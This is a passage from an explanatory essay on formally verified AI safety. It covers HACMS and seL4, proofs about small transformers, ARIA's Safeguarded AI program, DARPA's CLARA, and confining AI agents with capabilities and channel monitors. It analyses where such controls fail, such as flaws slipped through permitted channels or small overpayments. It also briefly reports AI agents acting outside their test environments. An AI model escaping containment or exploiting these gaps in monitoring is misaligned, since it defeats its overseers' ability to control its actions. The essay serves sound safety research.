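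The same difficulty appears in software, where the world consists of other programs. Suppose an AI writes a program that sends requests to databases across the internet. It is possible to prove that attackers cannot take over the program. But proving that the program never damages a database would require a description of every database it might contact, including undiscovered flaws, because a series of harmless-looking requests could trigger one. HACMS proved that outsiders could not interfere with a component, whereas most worries about AI concern the damage a system might do to the world around it.

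### Parts without contracts

The air team made its proofs manageable by dividing each aircraft into components with contracts, which the AGREE tool then combined. A language model also has parts, such as layers, but training adjusts them all together and no engineer assigned them separate functions, so there is nothing to write in a contract for a single layer. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that engineers would have to do "compositional verification without compositional specifications".

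They suggest tools that automatically find a suitable division and its contracts. They also suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of its learned parts, since "do not hit anything" is clearer than "recognize pedestrians correctly". The taxiing study specified the whole vehicle's behavior but still needed a model of the network's inputs.

Another idea is to extract the algorithm that a network has learned and write it as an ordinary program. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes an automated tool that did this for a network trained to add numbers. The tool produced Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. It is promising because the proof covers numbers outside the training data, but addition already has an exact definition,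 and an extracted program for conversation might be as hard to understand as the network.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove facts about transformers directly. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that set a lower limit on a model's accuracy.

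One can always prove a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input. If the input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible lists, which a computer can manage. Each extra number multiplies the work by 64, so a list of ten would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> runs. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

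The researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding gave a tighter bound on accuracy. One obstacle they identified is that a trained network follows its algorithm only approximately, and the deviations have no pattern that a short proof can use. The proof must therefore use the worst case for each one. If 100 deviations could each shift a score by up to 0.01, they would mostly cancel in practice, but the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, which may be enough to change the answer.

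These models are far smaller than GPT-2, and their task has one correct answer for every input. The experiment explains why proofs about transformers get worse as the models grow. It suggests that better solvers alone will not fix this, since researchers also lack knowledge of what the network does.

### Whether the proof matches the machine

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Critics reply that a proof describes a design, but the buyer of a DNA synthesizer needs to know that the machine in the laboratory matches that design. Checking the wiring would mean taking the machine apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet is worse off because they cannot tell which model is answering. Any useful guarantee would therefore need inspectors with continuing access to the developer's hardware and code,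 and that access could create security risks.

HACMS hardly faced this problem, because the people who relied on the proofs had built the aircraft or worked with those who had. Cryptographic hardware that reports which software it is running could help, but it adds another component that must work correctly.

Critics also doubted that AI would speed up this work in time. They accepted that AI might find proofs, but expected models and specifications to remain the bottleneck. By late 2026, they looked right on both points. AI agents had written millions of lines of proof about the Signal protocol, and DeepMind's team had spent most of its effort deciding what to prove.

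### Smaller claims that can be proved

The most convincing replies to these objections are proposals for more limited guarantees. Engineers can restrict the domain to one where good models exist, such as a power converter or a taxiing aircraft, or they can prove a weaker property. No one can prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful, but it may be possible to prove that it rejects every sequence on a fixed list. That specification is exact and requires no model of the human body. It does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so biologists would have to keep the list up to date.

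Dalrymple and colleagues list several modest goals of this sort, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They expect these to be useful even if the ambitious version fails.

The third reply is to verify the code an AI writes instead of the AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes this but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. If some developers build verified tools instead of generally capable AI, those who don't will have more capable products. This objection is hard to answer with mathematics because it is about what companies will choose to build. *Provably Safe AI* would answer it with a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits, which it compares to the rules for new drugs. Drug regulators, however, rely on patient trials,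 which are a form of testing.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The best-funded attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body modeled on DARPA. Dalrymple was the program's first director. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

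Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has succeeded Dalrymple, who is now a technical advisor. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, that this was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

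ARIA has since moved £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget, from training specialized AI models to building open-source tools for modeling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It let the first-round projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains that had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built models of their processes.

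Ammann's two reasons are that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects only those who use it, so open availability removed much of the original plan's purpose.

Neither reason for the program's retreat is that the modeling proved too difficult, so the retreat is not direct evidence for the critics. But the program has moved to the kind of work the critics consider feasible. In its thesis, it no longer promises control over powerful AI, and it lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain steerable enough through 2030 to be useful for writing proofs.

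Physical systems remain a later goal, and the tools are meant to handle them with *certificates*. Suppose a controller moves a machine from state x to state f(x) at each step, and engineers want to show that it settles at a target. In simplified form, they look for a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

> V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x except the target

V then works like a distance that shrinks at each step. If the controller halves its error x at each step, then f(x) = x/2, and V(x) = x² works because x²/4 is less than x². For a complicated machine, a neural network can search for V while a small, trusted program checks the result, the same separation of search and checking as with Lean. But f is a model of the machine, and the check does not show whether the real machine follows it.

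The main text of the 2024 paper does not mention HACMS or seL4. Ammann cites both to show that the cybersecurity plan is possible in principle, writing that verified components such as seL4 "held up under sustained red-teaming on real systems", including a helicopter with people on board. But the helicopter's version of seL4 lacked a complete proof at the time, so the flight is better evidence for isolation and careful design than for formal proof. The quadcopter is the better precedent because its mission computer had the kind of processor that seL4's full proofs covered.

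Kathleen Fisher, who founded HACMS, now leads ARIA. The agency announced in late 2025 that she would become chief executive in February 2026, and its *100 days in* (2026), an interview from May, confirms that she took up the post. (The announcement dates the Little Bird's flight under attack to 2014, but it took place in 2017.) Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted questions about a shift toward defense research. In this program, at least, a civilian project is also using a military result to justify open tools.

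ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects also resembles HACMS in having one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for teams that attack them. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a further call opened on September 4, with proposals due by October 31 and decisions by November 30. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through this further call and may fund none. Any it funds will have about a year before the program ends.

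### What CLARA counts as assurance

DARPA is trying to change the AI itself through CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a program that aims to build learning and logical reasoning into each other. DARPA's program page *CLARA*, from February 2026, argues that the usual practice of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model still gives weak assurance. Participants are to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

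The program's manager, Benjamin Grosof, defines assurance in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) as "verifiability with strong explainability". By this he means that the system automatically produces a logical proof of each answer, which an expert in the subject can follow without training in logic. He cites as a model his own 2015 pilot project on banking rules, in which software justified each decision line by line and, by his estimate, worked about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it was compared with.

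seL4's proof covers everything the kernel might do. A CLARA system would instead prove one answer at a time, by showing that it follows from stated rules and facts.

Suppose such a system has to add two handwritten digits. A neural network assigns probability 0.9 to the first being a 3 and probability 0.8 to the second being a 5. If the two judgments are independent, one can prove from the rules of arithmetic that the sum is 8 with probability at least 0.72. Every step can be inspected except the network's two probabilities. If the first digit is actually an 8, the proof is still valid, but the answer is probably wrong.

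Grosof's military example has the same weakness. One use he lists is a targeting system with a built-in rule against attacking anything too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the system applied the rule to the objects it had identified, but not that it had recognized the bus, which is the problem TaxiNet posed with runways. CLARA's targets reflect this division. The systems must be "fully verifiable", but DARPA will judge whether their decisions are correct by measuring them against existing systems.

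Reasoning with probabilities can also take too long. A system needs about 2<sup>600</sup> numbers, more than 10<sup>180</sup>, to describe fully how 600 yes-or-no statements depend on one another. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 61,440. CLARA researchers are to look for structure of this kind, so that computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. If the assumed structure, such as independence between groups, does not hold in the real world, the system will calculate wrong probabilities.

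DARPA (2026) scheduled awards for June 16 and the start of work for June 22. It plans 15 months of work on combining at least one learning method with one reasoning method, then nine months on combining three or more methods. Results are unlikely before 2027. Even full success would apply only to systems designed this way from the beginning, not to existing language models.

### What isolation offers

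The air team confined the quadcopter's camera software without specifying how it should behave. Engineers can confine an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, in the same way.

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair its accounting program. The agent's commands run in a partition on seL4 that has one capability to read a copy of the code and another to submit proposed changes, but none for the payment system. If the kernel and its configuration are correct and the hardware behaves as assumed, nothing the agent does in that partition can make a payment directly. This guarantee requires no definition of harm or model of human behavior, and it holds whatever the parameters of the agent's AI model are, because seL4's theorems cover malicious programs.

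But isolation does not filter what passes through a permitted channel. The agent could submit a change with a hidden flaw, and an employee could approve it. The false target on the helicopter also came through a permitted channel, and only the geofence stopped it.

Engineers can add similar monitors to an agent's channels where an exact limit exists. A monitor could allow payments only to listed suppliers and cap the total at $5,000 a day. It would stop a large theft but not a small overpayment to a listed supplier. Channels that carry ordinary language, such as email, have no exact test for a misleading message.

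An agent's usefulness also depends largely on what it can access. Each added capability lets it do more work and gives it another way to cause damage, so a tightly confined agent may be safe but not very useful.

The existing proofs don't cover the computers that run large models either. Those models run on many processors, with devices that write directly to memory, while seL4's proofs cover a single core and assume such devices behave correctly. Isolating the ordinary computer on which an agent's commands run is more realistic, though timing leaks could still occur there too.

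OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had acted outside the test environments meant to contain them. Isolation is the HACMS technique most directly relevant to such failures, but it depends on people defining the boundary correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent for which isolation would work unusually well. It would interact only with a theorem prover and could only add proved facts to a library, so the prover would check everything the agent produced.
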